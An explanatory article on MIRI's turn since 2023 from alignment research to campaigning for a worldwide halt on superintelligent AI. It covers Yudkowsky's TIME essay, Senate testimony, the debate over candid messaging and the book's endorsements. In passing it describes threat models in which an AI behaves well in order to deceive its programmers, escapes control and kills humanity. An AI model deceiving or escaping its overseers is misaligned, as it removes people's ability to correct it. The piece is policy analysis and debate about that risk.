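# MIRI's blunt public warnings of extinction from AI since 2023

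## MIRI's change of course and what it now says

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its research helped start the field of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Since 2023 MIRI has put that research second, and it now spends most of its effort telling the public and governments that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and that the major powers must act together to stop its development. In September 2025 its two best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made this argument in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

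Superintelligence means AI that is much better than humans at every kind of mental work; MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the long position statement on its website, extends the definition to economic and military capacities. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans. Frontier AI is the most capable AI of its day. The Overton window, a phrase from political commentary, is the range of positions people can hold in public at a given time without harming themselves politically.

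Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and became chair of its board in 2023. Soares, now its president, left a software job at Google to join in 2014 and became executive director a year later (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director*). Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, joined in 2012 after a master's degree in engineering and rose through operations roles, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page.

### Research, and the loss of hope in it

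Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, nearly the opposite of its current aim. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, says the founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After looking into this, Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in extinction risk and in better reasoning. Technical research became a main focus only in 2013.

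The first research program, agent foundations, was a mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to act in a world that contains it. Soares was the main author of most of the agenda, including a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. Two examples of the research from 2020 are Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism". The usual model separates an agent from its environment, with a fixed channel of inputs and outputs between them. Cartesian frames let the analyst choose that boundary, so the same physical situation can be divided into agent and environment in several ways. Infra-Bayesianism deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth, a case in which ordinary probability theory gives few guarantees. Some of MIRI's public work stayed closer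 to current practice. Evan Hubinger, for example, compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, assessing whether each would produce the intended goals and could compete with less careful methods.

From 2017 MIRI's leaders put more hope in a second line of work, most of which they kept private. They wanted new foundations for AI that people could align, without depending on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of a network's numbers that produces today's systems. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. Slow progress was part of the problem, because Soares saw the arrival of the first human-level AI as a deadline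 for the field and thought that research moving too slowly to meet it was worth dropping for something else.

After the failure, MIRI's leaders did not take up anyone else's program, because they remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen. They said that their next steps would probably not resemble the directions popular elsewhere. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee defended the earlier work, calling the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" and a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", while granting that the push produced essentially nothing.

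MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 searching for better plans, arguing with other researchers and writing up its background views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and did not think hard work alone could fix it.

### From the 2022 posts to the Senate

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, whose title announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The title was an April Fool's joke, but his pessimism was sincere. Two months later, Yudkowsky (2022) listed his reasons in *AGI Ruin*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full breadth of human ability.) He would settle for an AGI that carried out some decisive task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought existing techniques could not achieve even that.

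Yudkowsky argued that most of the lethality comes from having only one try. Engineers normally learn from failure, but nobody would survive to learn from a misaligned system strong enough to kill everyone. Developers therefore have to train and test weaker systems, whose mistakes people survive, and rely on the good behavior carrying over to a far stronger one. He expected that it would not. Some problems, such as a system behaving well to deceive its programmers, may appear only once the system is capable of the deception. Still, he did not call alignment impossible. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

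In the same list, Yudkowsky dismissed the policy MIRI now promotes. He wrote that humanity cannot just "decide not to build AGI" because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He added that if the leading developers all held back, they would only delay it, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

Nine months later he asked for something close to that exception. An open letter had called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in TIME on March 29, 2023, Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he had not signed. He thought six months was better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with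 no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved. At least on paper, the tracking and the falling cap meet his own objections of 2022.

Yudkowsky's proposals for enforcement caused controversy. He wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for violence, others as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky replied that all law rests on force and that an honest advocate says what enforcement could involve. He denied having proposed the first use of nuclear weapons, and said he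 meant the risk that a nuclear power would retaliate after the allies hit its datacenter with conventional arms. He granted that attacking a country outside the treaty would be extraordinary, and offered Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent.

He did not think any of this would happen. In the same notes, he explained that he had spent twenty years trying to have other options, then wrote, "I expect that we all die". That spring, he said of those years, "I consider myself to have failed" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

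The reception raised MIRI's hopes a little. Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* records that the TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and that ordinary people and policymakers took the argument more seriously than MIRI had expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, had begun to warn in public. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Page views are better evidence of curiosity than of agreement, and Bourgon himself claimed only "moderate success" for MIRI's communications. But hope in a technical solution had fallen further, partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some at MIRI had foreseen, so a modest political gain was enough to reorder MIRI's priorities.

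MIRI made the change official in October 2023, when *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023) stated that technical research was "no longer our top priority". Bourgon had been CEO on a trial basis since February and formally since June. Soares moved from executive director to president. He wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful paths. He added that wider awareness of AI had since opened some political ones, and that he thought Bourgon was better placed to pursue them. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, a title MIRI said reflected the influence his views already had. The three men disagreed about which research was promising, and the board gave each a separate research budget.

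A month later Bourgon took the message to the US Senate, at one of the AI Insight Forums run by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader. Schumer opened by asking each guest for a "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In his *Written statement* of November 29, Bourgon (2023) told the senators that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current understanding would end in loss of control, and that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built it before solving alignment. He added that existing systems posed no such threat.

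Bourgon's requests were milder than his claim. He asked for an office with power to license frontier AI, tests for dangerous capabilities with the results reported to government, clearer liability, a registry of advanced chips, and stricter enforcement of export controls. A more cautious organization could have made many of these requests. He also proposed the halt, in the form of an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe.

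### The strategy on paper

Bourgon's January 2024 update set three objectives. The first is policy work to raise the chance that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The second is communications, which supports the policy work. The third is research, which continues, though MIRI now thinks it less likely to succeed unless policy gives it more time. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts of this kind seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

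Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, dissented in the footnotes. She accepted a short push on communications and policy but thought research was MIRI's real advantage over the medium and long term. She thought the debate lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers inside the AI companies. She expected more from a growing consensus among researchers than from regulation within one to three years.

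In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. Its objective is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late". Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, while others hoped to shift it. Advisers had told her to be more diplomatic, but MIRI had considered and rejected that approach.

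MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff. Since many of them cannot check the argument, MIRI also wants to reach the people they consult, above all advisers with a background in national security. It does not expect to win over a large majority of recognized AI experts and does not think it needs to. The general public matters because elected officials want to please voters. Duleba still wanted to reach highly technical readers, partly because they make the most committed advocates and partly because only they can hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

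Duleba divided the output into "rock" and "wave". Rock content, meaning the website, articles and books, lasts for years. Wave content follows the news and appears in places such as social media and talk shows. Each was meant to lead people to the other. Someone might hear a MIRI spokesperson on a program, look up the website or read a book, then follow MIRI online and keep seeing reminders. When the team mapped that cycle, they found gaps almost everywhere, and Duleba chose to start with rock content. She listed a new website for newcomers, a short book for general audiences, and a detailed online reference for the complications that the book would have to leave out. The book published in September 2025 grew from that list.

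MIRI also named three things it would not put money or staff into:

- Protests and grassroots campaigning, which Duleba thought did not suit MIRI's strengths, though some of its staff protest as individuals.
- Demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. Other groups were already building these, and MIRI believes that the abilities it fears most cannot appear in a demonstration until it is too late to act.
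- Yudkowsky's personal fame. His time and energy were already a bottleneck, and MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson.

### The claim and the demand

MIRI's central claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence. In the book, the claim is that if any company or group anywhere builds one with techniques and understanding at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky had written nearly the same thing in his notes to the TIME article, where he said that if any group built a powerful enough AI "under anything remotely like present conditions, everyone will die."

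The book's title omits the qualification about present methods, so a reader who knows only the title will think the claim is stronger than it is. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares holds that superintelligence must kill everyone no matter how it is built. The strength of the wording also varies between texts. The book and Yudkowsky's notes predict that everyone will die, with no hedge about likelihood. MIRI's position statement calls extinction "the expected outcome" and Bourgon's Senate testimony calls it the "most likely outcome", and both phrases leave room for survival. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, summarizes the book with an "almost certainly" that the book's main sentence lacks. These differences are small compared with the distance between MIRI and most of its critics, but anyone who wants to test the claim needs to know which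 version is meant.

The argument for it has four steps:

1. AI will not stop at the human level. In the game of Go, one system went from knowing nothing to beating every human in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge or redesign a program far more easily than evolution can alter a brain.
2. A superintelligence will very likely behave as if it has goals.
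3. The goals will very likely be the wrong ones. Bourgon told the Senate that developers "grow" modern AI more than they build it: they design a learning procedure, run it on data, and get trillions of numbers that nobody can read. They have no reliable way to put a chosen goal into those numbers or to check which goal is there.
4. Wrong goals in something that capable are lethal. No malice need enter into it. Humans have driven many species to extinction without hating them, because human aims conflicted with what those species needed. Yudkowsky compares resistance to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player.

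Each of the last three steps has serious opponents, whose objections to MIRI's confidence come later.

MIRI therefore calls for a global halt, in which the major powers would jointly stop developing frontier AI under an agreement that they enforce. It still wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems once people know how to do so safely, and Duleba said that never building them would be tragic. To get to that point, Yudkowsky and Soares think people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result, rather than attempt it at their present level of ability.

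MIRI also makes a smaller request than a halt, which it calls an "off switch". Governments and companies would set up in advance international controls on computing hardware, and working procedures, so that they could stop dangerous development quickly if they ever decided to. A government can agree to this without accepting the conditional claim, as long as it thinks it might accept the claim later.

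MIRI's position on force has hardly changed since 2023. In an interview that Gioino reported in October 2026, Soares said he could imagine favoring air strikes on Canadian data centers if Canada was trying to make a superintelligence and had a real chance of succeeding. He compared this to American strikes on Iranian enrichment sites.

### The odds

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" gives no probability that everyone will die. For that one also needs the chance that someone builds it. Leaving aside other ways in which AI might end humanity, the two combine by multiplication:

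chance of extinction within ten years = chance of superintelligence within ten years × chance of extinction if someone builds it

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of superintelligence within ten years is 70%, and the chance that it kills everyone if built is 95%. These are not MIRI's figures. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, or about 67%. If a halt cuts the first number to 10%, the overall chance falls to 9.5%, but the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if built is still 95%. A person can therefore believe the book's title and still expect humanity to survive. Two people who both put the overall chance near 20% may also disagree sharply about the two probabilities behind it, if one thinks superintelligence is unlikely but deadly and the other thinks it is almost certain but probably survivable.

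MIRI spent about twenty years on alignment research, which is an attempt to lower the second number in the product. It then concluded that nobody would lower that number in time and turned to lowering the first.

In a poll of most MIRI researchers in the fall of 2023, the median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, though MIRI expects superintelligence to follow quickly. The current text of *The Problem* does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says it would be moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away.

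The clearest overall figure comes from Soares. On a podcast in 2026, Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked him whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. Soares answered that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". He added that he did not think the outcome was inevitable and that he was doing everything he could to stop it. His figure already takes into account the chance that AI development is halted. If superintelligence, once built, has a 95% chance of causing extinction, his figure implies at least a 53% chance that someone builds it in the coming decade. Soares is much more confident that superintelligence would cause extinction if built than that extinction will happen within ten years. He likened the former to playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of losing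 but unsure which piece would give checkmate.

Yudkowsky's forecasts are harder to put a number on. The percentages in *AGI Ruin* are standards he would accept, and he gives his own estimate there in words, as roughly certain death with the techniques people have. "I expect that we all die" is an overall forecast without a figure or a date. He told the TED audience that nobody knows how to calculate when AI will pass humanity, and offered a "wild guess" that it would take zero to two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

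Other people's risk estimates often appear beside MIRI's claim even though they are not the same kind of claim. *The Problem* quotes Hinton's suggestion of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and a later remark in which he put the existential threat above 50%. The first figure is an overall probability for a fixed period, so a reader cannot compare it with the conditional claim in the book's title without knowing how likely Hinton thinks superintelligence is within that period.

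## The case that candor works better than moderation

MIRI thinks candor works better than moderation. It practices candor by saying what danger it believes in and how large it believes that danger is. Many organizations that share its fears practice moderation, stating a milder or more familiar concern than their real one to keep their credibility or win a partial measure. A person could accept every step of MIRI's argument about superintelligence and still think it unwise to repeat it to a senator. In 2025, Soares urged everyone else who fears AI to adopt candor too.

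### Three reasons from 2024

Duleba made the official case for candor in MIRI's communications strategy. People had urged her to be more diplomatic by staying well inside the Overton window, building status and credibility, and not risking any of it by being weird. She thought the advice was well meant, and gave three reasons for ignoring it.

The first argument is for a division of labor. Plenty of organizations already build coalitions and trade concessions, and Duleba wrote that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but give the public a "watered-down version". That leaves room for a candid group, and MIRI is well placed to be one. This reasoning holds even if moderation is the right policy for most groups, because one more moderate voice adds little. But it gives the other groups no reason to change, and it weakens as more of them speak as bluntly as MIRI.

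Duleba's second reason is that audiences have gone numb to ordinary political speech and can tell when someone is manipulating them, though she cited no evidence for this. She called the performance MIRI had opted out of "kayfabe", a professional wrestling term for the shared pretense that staged fights are real.

The third reason, which Duleba thought was probably the most important, is that MIRI wants a worldwide ban on frontier AI, and joining one would mean giving up a lot of money and perhaps a military advantage. A legislator who worries that chatbots might help terrorists make a pathogen has a good reason to require safety tests before a model's release, but a poor reason to join a ban. Only something on the scale of extinction could justify those losses, so a campaign that never mentions extinction could win everything it asks for and still be far from a halt. Duleba wrote that policymakers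 will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children.

The "only if" half of that is plausible for a measure as drastic as a global halt, though governments might slow AI down for other reasons, such as jobs. The "if" half is weaker, because a politician can understand the danger and still keep racing if he fears a rival more. J.D. Vance, the US vice president, had recently read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI slips out of human control, when an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if something like that began to happen. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

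### What counts as candor

Three months before the book came out, Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, extended Duleba's case for bluntness beyond MIRI. He told everyone who worries about AI, especially people who work in AI policy, to say what they believe "loudly and often".

He calls candor "courage" and its absence "cowardice", and says that both words describe the content of a statement, not its tone. He grants that speakers who come across as arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash. In his example, a courageous speaker states the belief plainly to a senator, says the senator doesn't have to agree, offers to go through the reasons at any time, and suggests working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. Speakers can be candid in this sense and still support small measures, as long as they don't use those measures to hide the larger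 fear.

In the comments, Soares gave examples of courageous and cowardly statements. One courageous example is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Another is a developer's admission that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that he is building superintelligence anyway because he expects to do it better than the next guy, though Soares finds the conduct itself a bit cowardly. One cowardly example is "it'd be bad if AIs were used to enable terrorists to make bioweapons", said by someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger. Another is "In some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk", said by someone who thinks the danger is substantial. Both statements would be fine from people who meant exactly that and no more.

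He also distrusts the word "risk", because people use it for remote possibilities. He wrote that if a car is hurtling toward a cliff, the thing to say is "STOP", and that proposing a talk about "gravity risks" is a bit cowardly.

The standard depends on what the speaker believes, so it does not commit anyone to MIRI's message. One commenter who rejects the claim in the book's title still agreed strongly with Soares on this point, and held the "obvious and sensible" position that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another, who reasoned from a risk of around 25%, said they could not honestly tell people that the whole thing should stop, because a movement to stop AI might make many possible futures much worse. This commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who confidently argued that the Shah's regime had to go, but turned out to have said nothing useful about what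 would follow it.

Soares expects more than this from people with such estimates, at least if they build AI. In a tweet quoted under the LessWrong post *The title is reasonable*, he found it weird that someone would give their own technology a 25% chance of killing everyone and not add that the world would be better off if everyone, "including me, was stopped". The charge of cowardice doesn't fit people who haven't drawn that conclusion, even if it may well follow from the 25%, because they aren't hiding it. If everyone who fears AI spoke with complete candor, the public would hear a wide range of opinions, with MIRI's at one end.

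### The argument in steps

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, pressed Soares on what his dinner anecdote (told below) was meant to support, and Soares responded by restating the essay as a numbered list. It has three main claims:

1. People who are moved by one concern, such as the race to superintelligence, often talk about another, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, perhaps because they think it will go down better.
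2. Doing this is a grave mistake.
3. Many of them confuse "I would be uncomfortable saying this" with "this would go over poorly", and so they fail to learn from evidence that audiences are receptive.

He gave several reasons for the second claim. The substitute concern is often no more palatable than the real one, and raising it uses up a meeting that could have covered superintelligence. Doing so also sounds suspicious, confuses listeners who are trying to work out what is going on, and can make enemies of people who agree about the great danger but disagree about how to handle the lesser one. Elsewhere in the thread he added that it damages future credibility, because an official who hears only about bioweapons this year may be exasperated to hear next year that everyone is on track to die.

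A listener cannot see what a speaker is leaving out, but Soares explains how the listener might still become suspicious in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the book's online supplement. If a speaker privately thinks an issue is secondary, the reasons for thinking so also leave weak spots in the speaker's case for treating it as urgent. The listener notices that something doesn't add up and concludes that the speaker is either confused or holding back, and so not a promising ally.

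Understating a danger can backfire in a similar way. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people are often told to care about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and have learned to tune it out. If someone believes the danger is large but presents it as a long shot to sound reasonable, people are likely to tune out that warning too.

The wasted meeting is a real loss only if the official would have listened to the candid version. If the word "extinction" would have ended the conversation, nothing was lost by spending the hour on bioweapons. Confusion and suspicion could do harm even where candor goes badly, and the speaker then has to compare two poor options. The third claim, that sensible people keep making this mistake out of embarrassment, could be right even if they are also correct that their audiences would recoil. Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047, California's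 failed AI safety bill, drew opposite lessons from its defeat about whether the bill had been too blunt or too timid.

Soares also makes a smaller point, that candor delivered with obvious shame is a poor test of candor because listeners respond to the shame. This is believable, and one commenter reported that talking about AI danger in an ashamed way had rarely if ever gone well. But it makes the whole argument harder to refute, because whenever a blunt statement gets a bad reaction, a supporter of candor can say the speaker must have seemed ashamed. To rule that out, someone would have to rate the delivery before learning how the audience reacted, and nobody in the discussion had tried this.

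Soares and Shlegeris also disagreed about how common the problem is. Soares suspected that people in AI safety argue so much over whether the risk is 25% or 90% that, when an official asks how bad things look, they convey only the uncertainty and forget that both camps think the race is reckless. Shlegeris doubted that this was a big effect and didn't know anyone who spoke to officials without conviction for that reason. Another participant replied that few people consistently meet the very demanding standard of speaking with conviction when the stakes feel high.

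The book's supplement adds two arguments that do not depend on how listeners react. One is that superintelligence requires different remedies from other AI dangers. Rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism would not stop a company from building superintelligence. Soares accepts that some measures help with both and that pointing out the overlap can win support, but he thinks the world is extremely unlikely to stumble into an adequate response without looking at the actual problem. He writes that he has watched friends in policy warn about chatbot-assisted bioterrorism for years without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence. This is a fair but limited point, since candor had not achieved that by then either.

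The other argument is that there may not be enough time to start people on familiar worries and gradually introduce the risk of extinction. Anyone who expects superintelligence to take several decades can set this argument aside. MIRI doesn't expect that, so the argument matters a lot to MIRI, but it also counts against part of MIRI's own plan. Duleba accepted that MIRI might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term" and trusted that its reputation for straight talk would survive. The benefits of such a reputation come slowly, and MIRI doubts that it has much time.

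### A dinner with an elected official

Soares concedes that much of what he sees in Washington fits either view. In January 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign because Cruz was somewhat dismissive, while Soares thought it was a good sign because Cruz was at least asking. Soares puts more weight on an evening in late 2024 and the praise for the book.

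Soares says that at the dinner he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds in front of an elected official, whom he doesn't name. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians figure out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, leading to a superintelligence that would wipe humanity "completely off the map". He thought this process could start in as little as three years. The other guests later told Soares they were surprised. He says they have been more candid at meetings since, and this seems to him to have had good effects.

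In the version in the book's supplement, guests bring up AI-assisted terrorists, but the Iranians aren't mentioned. Soares refers there to "dinners," so he may be merging several evenings. He also says he isn't free to share all the details, so readers have to rely on his account.

Taken at face value, the story is good evidence that people who fear extinction can underestimate how many officials share that fear. It is weak evidence that candor persuades, because the official arrived already convinced. The guests' caution didn't spoil the conversation, since the official replied to a moderate remark with a candid one. The anecdote is most useful for imagining a different official, with the same fears and less nerve, who hears the talk of Iranian nuclear material and decides that his own worries would sound odd there. He would stay quiet about extinction, as the guests had, even though they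 all believed the same thing.

Soares says he sometimes hears a more cynical reading, that elected officials tell their supporters what they want to hear. Officials risk little by voicing worry about AI at a private dinner with people who share it. Shlegeris objected that the story was evidence about which beliefs go over well, but not much evidence about how to express them. He also thought that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that the dinner came before OpenAI's o3 model and before the Chinese company DeepSeek caught Washington's attention. He said he had found congressional staff receptive as early as the summer of 2023, which was a large part of why he had proposed the book to Yudkowsky.

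In the same thread, a former organizer at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, described the poor results of recruiting people through other issues. The organizer had once thought that people recruited for any reason would eventually come to care about extinction, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about the animals. But when the organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with some 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, the response was "literally" nothing. Media campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. After about a year, the organizer decided that the threat of extinction should be "front-and-centre" in everything the group did, even in a protest about something narrower, such as Google DeepMind breaking a safety commitment.

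This anecdote deserves more weight than most, because the person who tells it turned against their own earlier strategy. Still, nobody sent the same 80,000 artists a message about extinction, and they might have ignored that too.

### Who endorsed the book, and who didn't

Soares's main evidence is the response to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He describes the refusals as well as the praise.

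| Group | Number approached | Response, according to Soares |
|---|---|---|
| National security figures | About 7 | 5 gave strong praise, 1 gave a qualified statement, 1 said they had no time |
| People with a loose personal link to the authors or their friends | Unknown | Most gave a solid endorsement |
| Famous people who got a cold email, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Unknown | Few replied |
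| Media personalities | Unknown | A whole tier said they don't really endorse books; many of those offered an appearance on their shows |
| People who work in AI | Unknown | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Unknown | Most declined to comment; some gave private praise |

Only one row has a denominator. MIRI tried to keep a table of the people it had approached through personal connections, but the table "quickly devolved into chaos". Soares can't recall any of those approaches failing, but he suspects a few did. Even if MIRI had drawn the seven national security figures at random from their profession, strong praise from five of them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 29% and 96%, at the 95% confidence level.

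In the discussion under *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Bourgon, 2025), a member of the MIRI team explained that, apart from the "usual suspects", MIRI had chosen potential endorsers mostly for how helpful their endorsement would be, with less thought for whether they would like the book. The same person would have bet against several of those who ended up endorsing it, including the geneticist George Church, the economist and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, whom one longtime reader would have called scornful of worries about extinction. If MIRI remembers its expectations correctly, it was not just collecting signatures from people it knew to be friendly, which is the best feature of this evidence.

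A commenter in that discussion had argued that the praise was worthless as evidence because MIRI had filtered it. Someone else replied that employers find job references useful even though the applicant picks them. The critic reasonably answered that an applicant has to choose from a short list of people who know them well, whereas an author can ask a very long list of people who may know nothing about the subject and print only the positive replies. The critic did concede that the endorsements were some evidence, though very weak. Another commenter, who had watched many AI safety projects seek endorsements of this caliber and fail, thought the blurbs show "extremely little" about whether the book is correct but do show a change in what prominent people will put their names to. The book's blunt title strengthens that second point, because a retired general who praised a book called *Smarter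 Than Us* would be committing to almost nothing.

The endorsements are milder than their number suggests. The supplement prints statements from six people with national security careers, which matches Soares's figures. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear adviser in the Obama White House, came closest to the book's claim, calling the book a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Emma Sky, a former political adviser to the US military in Iraq, relayed the authors' view that slightly misaligned AI "could" end civilization. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary of homeland security, said the issue demands attention but added, in a passage the supplement leaves out, that readers "don't have to agree with the predictions or prescriptions". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who set up the Pentagon's AI center, gave the qualified statement. He doubted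 that AI's present course leads to extinction, allowed that his doubt might be a failure of imagination, and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

None of the six explicitly calls for a worldwide halt. They ask for guardrails, caution, or collective action. Duleba's third reason was that only the full message can motivate so large a measure. The blurbs show that respected people will take the full message seriously, but not that it moves them to support a halt.

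Some people in the middle are missing from the public responses. According to one commenter who had seen the responses, others with views like Shanahan's found the book compelling but not wholly convincing and did not want to say so publicly. Bourgon reports that members of Congress, the executive branch and their staff have offered praise in private but not in public. MIRI received few negative reactions, but the MIRI team member granted that some readers who disliked the book may not have written back. The largest gap is the silence of people who work in AI, the group best able to judge the argument. Many of them have an employer to think of, so their silence doesn't mean they disagree.

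Soares draws his conclusion about meetings with staffers mostly from readers who got the book through someone they trust. Bernanke got his copy because a friend of the authors plays board games online every week with a childhood friend, whose father is a well-connected economist. The childhood friend was hooked by the book and passed it on. A reader who receives a few hundred pages on a trusted recommendation is in a very different position from a staffer who hears "everyone will die" from a stranger in the first five minutes of a meeting.

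The person who told the Bernanke story also guessed that the book would have earned roughly the same blurbs in 2021, and maybe even in 2016. If so, the endorsements suggest that the Overton window had been wider all along than cautious people assumed, rather than that it had moved. This is close to what Soares was trying to prove. His friend from the SB 1047 effort disagreed, admitting that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the window but pointing out that success in 2025 does not mean the same approach would have worked in 2023. A commenter who had worked on an AI report in 2023 agreed with the friend, recalling heavy resistance behind the scenes to printing words like "extinction" and even "AGI".

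The endorsements cannot show that candor worked better than moderation would have, because no one gave similar readers a book that made the same argument with a gentler claim. They do count against the strong version of the fear, that serious people will shun anyone who bluntly warns of extinction. The LessWrong moderator who featured Soares's essay found its argument "only moderately convincing" for much the same reason, and suspected that a lot of effort had gone into getting strong snippets. The moderator asked for proper research on which rhetoric works on which audience. Experiments on persuasion can supply some of that research.

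### Whether speakers owe it anyway

A speaker might also owe the listener candor whether or not it works. MIRI's texts mix this idea with the claim that candor works. Duleba wrote that MIRI is "simply telling the truth as we know it", and then gave three reasons that all concern results. The first objection to moderation in the book's supplement is that "It's not honest", but the explanation that follows is mostly about getting caught. Soares says people regularly tell him that he is an idealist in love with truth who is trying to evade a tradeoff between honesty and effectiveness. He replies that there is hardly any tradeoff in this case.

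His own examples suggest where the duty of honesty might begin. Someone who says that AI-assisted bioweapons would be bad has said something true, and probably believes it. A lobbyist who cares about two dangers can spend a meeting on the smaller one without deceiving anybody, except in some settings, such as when a senator has just asked what worries the lobbyist most. But someone who calls a danger "unlikely" while believing it to be substantial has misstated their view, and a senator who relies on that statement will weigh the danger wrongly.

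The argument from honesty is narrower than the argument from effectiveness, but no experiment can overturn it. If good evidence showed that officials respond better to talk of bioweapons, someone who had adopted candor purely for its results should switch, while someone who thinks officials are entitled to an adviser's real opinion would stay candid and accept having less influence. Duleba's promise to keep updating the strategy as MIRI learns fits the first attitude, and her line about simply telling the truth fits the second.

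## The book campaign and what followed it

The people who praised the book in June 2025 had read it before it went on sale, and MIRI then had to find buyers. By launch day, September 16, its staff had worked on the project for 18 months, mostly behind the scenes, according to MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025). The project therefore began around March 2024, shortly before Duleba published the MIRI strategy that called for a short book for general readers. Duleba also mentioned videos and possibly film, and conceded that the effect of any one channel is hard to measure.

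### From the announcement to the launch

Soares announced the book in May 2025, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. He hoped that if public figures started talking about the danger, other people would stop feeling that they had to discuss it "in hushed tones". A book can help with this because it gives a talk-show host a reason to invite the author and a politician something to hold up, as Representative Brad Sherman did at a congressional hearing in January 2026.

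The title helps too, since nobody can name the book without repeating its claim. It is also the first half of a slogan on the book's website, where a page called *March to Stop Superintelligence* follows it with "So: don't build it". The US subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, is as unqualified as the title.

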